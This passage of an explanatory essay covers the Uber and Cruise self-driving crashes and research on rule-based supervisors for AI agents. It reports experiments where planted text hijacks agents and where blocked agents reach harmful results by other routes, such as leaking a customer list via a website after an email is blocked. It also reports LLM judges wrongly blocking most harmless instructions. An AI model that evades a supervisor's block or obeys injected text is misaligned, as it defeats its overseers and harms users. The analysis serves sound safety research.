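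A rule Uber had deliberately written then used up most of the remaining time. If avoiding a crash required sharper braking than the software's limits allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If braking within the limits still could not prevent the crash after that second, the software only sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, although hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

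Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make its cars brake or swerve violently for no reason. Sudden braking is dangerous in traffic. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though false alarms didn't necessarily cause these collisions.

The delay made the impact much faster. Tempe police calculated that the car could slow by about 9 metres per second every second on that road, which is more than the software's limit of 7. If the car had braked that hard as soon as the software recognised the emergency, and the brakes had taken a fifth of a second to respond, it would have hit Herzberg at about 14 mph instead of 39, according to the usual stopping-distance formula.

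Uber relied on the operator to handle such emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact.

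### When a rule depends on a model's eyesight

A rule to brake for anyone crossing the road wouldn't have saved Herzberg either, because the software never identified her as a person. Such a rule relies on the same perception system as the rest of the car, so a single perception error can make both fail.

Suppose a perception system overlooks one pedestrian in 1,000. If a safety rule has its own sensors, which also overlook one in 1,000, and the errors are independent, the car will overlook only one in a million. If the rule uses the first system's output, the car will still overlook one in 1,000, even if the rule is proven to brake for every pedestrian the system reports.

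Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warn of the same problem in models that both predict an action's outcome and judge whether the action is a good idea. They also imagine a robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. If the model loses track of the obstacle, it may predict a clear path, and the planner may choose that path when the robot has too little time left to stop.

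A crash in San Francisco shows how hard it is to remove this dependence. On 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but ran her over. It stopped for a fraction of a second, then drove forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her underneath.

Cruise (2024) released an investigation it had commissioned from a law firm, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the incident. The taxi had followed its rules but applied them to a wrong description of the crash.

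After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on what the taxi had hit and on which side. It should have classified this crash as a frontal collision and made an emergency stop. Instead, it classified the crash as a side collision, for which the response was to pull over to the outermost lane, away from traffic.

Cruise's rules treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian in case the software didn't recognise a person, so the taxi's uncertain classification of the woman didn't affect its response. But the response still depended on her location. Just before the impact, the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her beside the taxi. A map error made things worse. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software didn't accept the spot as a place to stop.

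Philip Koopman, the self-driving expert who commented on Waymo's stalled cars, thinks the taxi should have waited for a remote worker. He points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that remote staff were connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman objects that the term only describes a stable stop, which needn't carry the least possible risk. He suspects that Cruise designed the taxi to pull over quickly because people had criticised its cars for blocking traffic.

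Waymo's cars did harm during the San Francisco power cut by stopping and waiting for help, whereas Cruise's taxi did harm when it moved after a collision without waiting. Writing a better rule requires thinking of both situations in advance. Such a rule might let a car clear a junction by itself but require it to stay still after a collision until a person has checked the cameras.

Koopman advises readers to assume that the commissioned reports present Cruise as favorably as possible. This caution matters most when judging whether the taxi could have avoided hitting the woman. Exponent says it may not have been able to, but Koopman stresses Exponent's own calculation that braking as soon as she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have prevented contact. The pullover is less open to dispute, because Exponent accepts that an alert human driver wouldn't have driven on without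 investigating.

### Fewer misses or fewer false blocks

Uber reduced false alarms, but this delayed its response to a real emergency. Any supervisor that can't be sure which actions are bad faces a similar trade-off, which Ray's second theorem makes precise. With a given set of information and a given miss rate, a supervisor has to block some minimum share of good actions, and no cleverer rule or combination of judges can go below it. A supervisor at that minimum can block fewer good actions only if it gets more information or accepts more misses.

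One of Ray's experiments shows how much it matters whether a supervisor knows where an instruction came from. It used 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one instruction came from the user and the other from untrusted text that a tool had returned. A supervisor that sees only the call can't tell which one is authorised. When a mid-sized language model was also given the source of the instruction, it gave the unauthorised call a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A smaller model did so in only 15 and a very small one in none, so the supervisor must also be able to use information about the source.

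Even a low false-block rate is expensive when bad actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are bad, and a supervisor catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the good ones:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 9 | 1 |
| Good actions | about 100 | about 9,890 |

Only about 8% of the blocks are justified, so a clerk who investigates them may start releasing them unread. The supervisor also raises the number of wrong outcomes from 10 to 101. It still does more good than harm if a bad action does at least 11 times as much harm as a wrongful block, and killing a pedestrian is easily that much worse than a needless hard stop. For half of its blocks to be justified, its false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

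Language models that act as judges can block far more than 1% of harmless instructions. Ray tested them on 132 short instructions, 35 of them harmful, and set the thresholds so that each judge should miss at most 10% of the harmful ones. One judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. Its threshold was stricter than necessary because the method had so few harmful examples to learn from. The judges also saw the instructions without the surrounding conversation. On a separate hand-picked set of 60 tool calls, another judge missed 6% of the bad ones and blocked only 3% of the good ones.

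### A blocked agent tries something else

If a company tests a new rule on a log of what its agent did last month, it can't see what the agent would have done after being blocked. Suppose two agents have identical logs, and each tries to email a customer list to a stranger. When a rule blocks the email, one agent gives up, but the other posts the list on a website. The rule prevents the leak only for the first agent, and nobody could have predicted that from the logs. Ray proves that no method can reliably predict how well a supervisor will perform from such logs and the judge's scores alone.

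Ray also ran an agent with the supervisor switched on. The agent was a small language model doing banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, while planted text tried to take control of it. There were 949 runs under each condition:

| | No supervisor | Light supervisor | Strict supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

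The strict supervisor cut successful attacks by over 90%, but only by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. On the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a supervisor, yet the strict supervisor reduced the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%. The light supervisor's effect on attacks could be due to chance.

Ray then repeated the 389 runs from the other three kinds of task and compared each one with and without a supervisor. Under the strict supervisor, 34 attacks that had succeeded without it now failed, but five succeeded only when it was on. Ray explains these five by saying that a block can push the agent into a different attack. Under the light supervisor, 29 attacks that had succeeded without it failed, and 22 succeeded only when it was on. A test on recorded behaviour could have counted the prevented attacks, but it would have missed the new ones. Some of the 22 may be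 ordinary variation, because Ray's two tests of these runs without a supervisor also produced different numbers of successful attacks, 45 and 38.

A supervisor can do better if it keeps a record of what it has blocked. In a worked example by Ray, a blocked agent gets one more try. The second attempt is bad 60% of the time if the first looked suspicious, and 2% of the time if the first looked innocent, but it looks the same in both cases. If a company accepts a 5% chance that a bad action gets through, a supervisor that takes the first attempt into account wrongly blocks an average of 0.55 good actions per task. One that considers only the current attempt and whether it is the first or second blocks 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold blocks 1.14.

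### Do readable decisions cost accuracy?

An interpretable decision layer, such as a scorecard, might be less accurate than a complex model. For tables of meaningful facts, the loss often seems small. Rudin, a strong advocate of readable models, argues that simple and complex models tend to perform about equally well on such data. Her short rule list predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which can use far more information, but this may be because rearrest is hard to predict from any records. The example doesn't show that a short list would do as well on millions of card transactions, where fraud may depend on complicated combinations of facts.

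For images, the loss in accuracy depends on whether the listed features include the information needed for the decision. Koh and colleagues found that concept bottleneck models graded knee X-rays about as accurately as an ordinary neural network, but were somewhat less accurate at identifying birds. Doctors already grade arthritis from a few visible features, so a short list probably captures most of what matters, while two bird species may differ in ways the list leaves out.

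There is less evidence for text. The laboratory safety monitors caught fewer dangers when a language model had filled in their forms than when people had checked the forms. The test didn't include an unreadable supervisor, which might have caught fewer or more.

Simple written rules may work better than a complex model when data is scarce. Ray's theorem implies that sorting cases into categories can never improve the best possible trade-off, because it removes information, but real models don't reach that trade-off. If a company has records of only 200 frauds, a complex model may learn accidental patterns in them, while a four-line scorecard is less likely to.

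The loss is clearest when a model makes a detailed prediction and the rules keep only a category. Suppose the accounts agent estimates the chance that each invoice is wrong, and the decision layer labels everything below 2.6% "green" because, if a wrong payment costs $200, a check is worthwhile only above that point. Invoices with a 2% and a 0.001% chance of being wrong are both green, and neither is worth checking. If a wrong payment would cost $50,000 instead, the expected loss is $1,000 on the first invoice and 50 cents on the second, but a rule that receives only the label has to treat them alike.

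More categories would preserve more of the prediction but make the layer harder to check. A manager can read the scorecard's 16 combinations in a few minutes, but ten facts with three levels each would produce 59,049.

### Keeping rules up to date

A rule can stop working properly even if nobody changes it. For example, an accounts department might hold payments to any supplier whose bank details changed in the past month. If a bank merger gives 200 honest suppliers new account numbers, the department will hold payments to all of them. If fraudsters learn about the rule, they can announce a new account and wait 31 days before sending a bill. Angry suppliers will soon complain about the held payments, but the department may not discover the fraud until the money has gone.

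Companies often improve their rules after an accident. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles a month after its crash. Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when it reclassifies the object, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't prevent a crash. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told investigators the new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own estimate for a crash its engineers had studied in detail, so it suggests that they fixed this fault but is weak evidence about how the software would handle the next unexpected situation.

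A company can find some outdated rules earlier by recording how often each one blocks something. A sudden rise may mean conditions have changed. A rule that hasn't blocked anything for a year may be obsolete, but it may also protect against something rare, so the company should find out why it exists before deleting it.

### Why narrow rules can still be worth having

Defenders of rules can accept these limits and reply that rules don't have to cover everything. An agent may be able to take thousands of different actions, but relatively few are both serious and impossible to undo, such as sending money, deleting data or emailing outsiders. A company can write strict rules for those and correct most other mistakes afterwards.

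Rules like this can also avoid some of the other problems. For example, a daily cap on payments to each recipient doesn't depend on a learned model's description. A blocked agent can't get around the cap by trying again, because every payment to that recipient counts towards the same total. The agent could still pay somebody else, however.

The cost can be modest. Suppose the department holds every payment above $10,000 for a clerk to check, which delays 20 honest invoices a day. At $20 for each delay and $2 for each check, the rule costs $440 a day. If the clerk recognises half of all frauds, the rule saves an average of $200,000 each time somebody attempts a $400,000 fraud. It pays for itself if such attempts happen more than once in about 450 working days, even if it stops no other errors.

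The two crashes also give this view some support. Uber's modified Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but this was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars could interfere and the brakes couldn't prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo has an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But emergency braking with separate sensors and no one-second delay might well have saved her without a rule about jaywalking.

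In San Francisco, a simple fault rule eventually stopped the Cruise taxi. The trapped woman's body made one wheel turn differently from the others, and the software stopped the taxi because of this mismatch, though it still hadn't recognised that she was there. Koopman notes that the taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. But the rule could only limit her injuries, because the mismatch didn't appear until the taxi was already dragging her.

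This defence of narrow rules is weaker when most actions are hard to undo, as in driving. A chatbot likewise can't take back what it has told a distressed person, and its replies contain nothing as easy to check as a payment amount.
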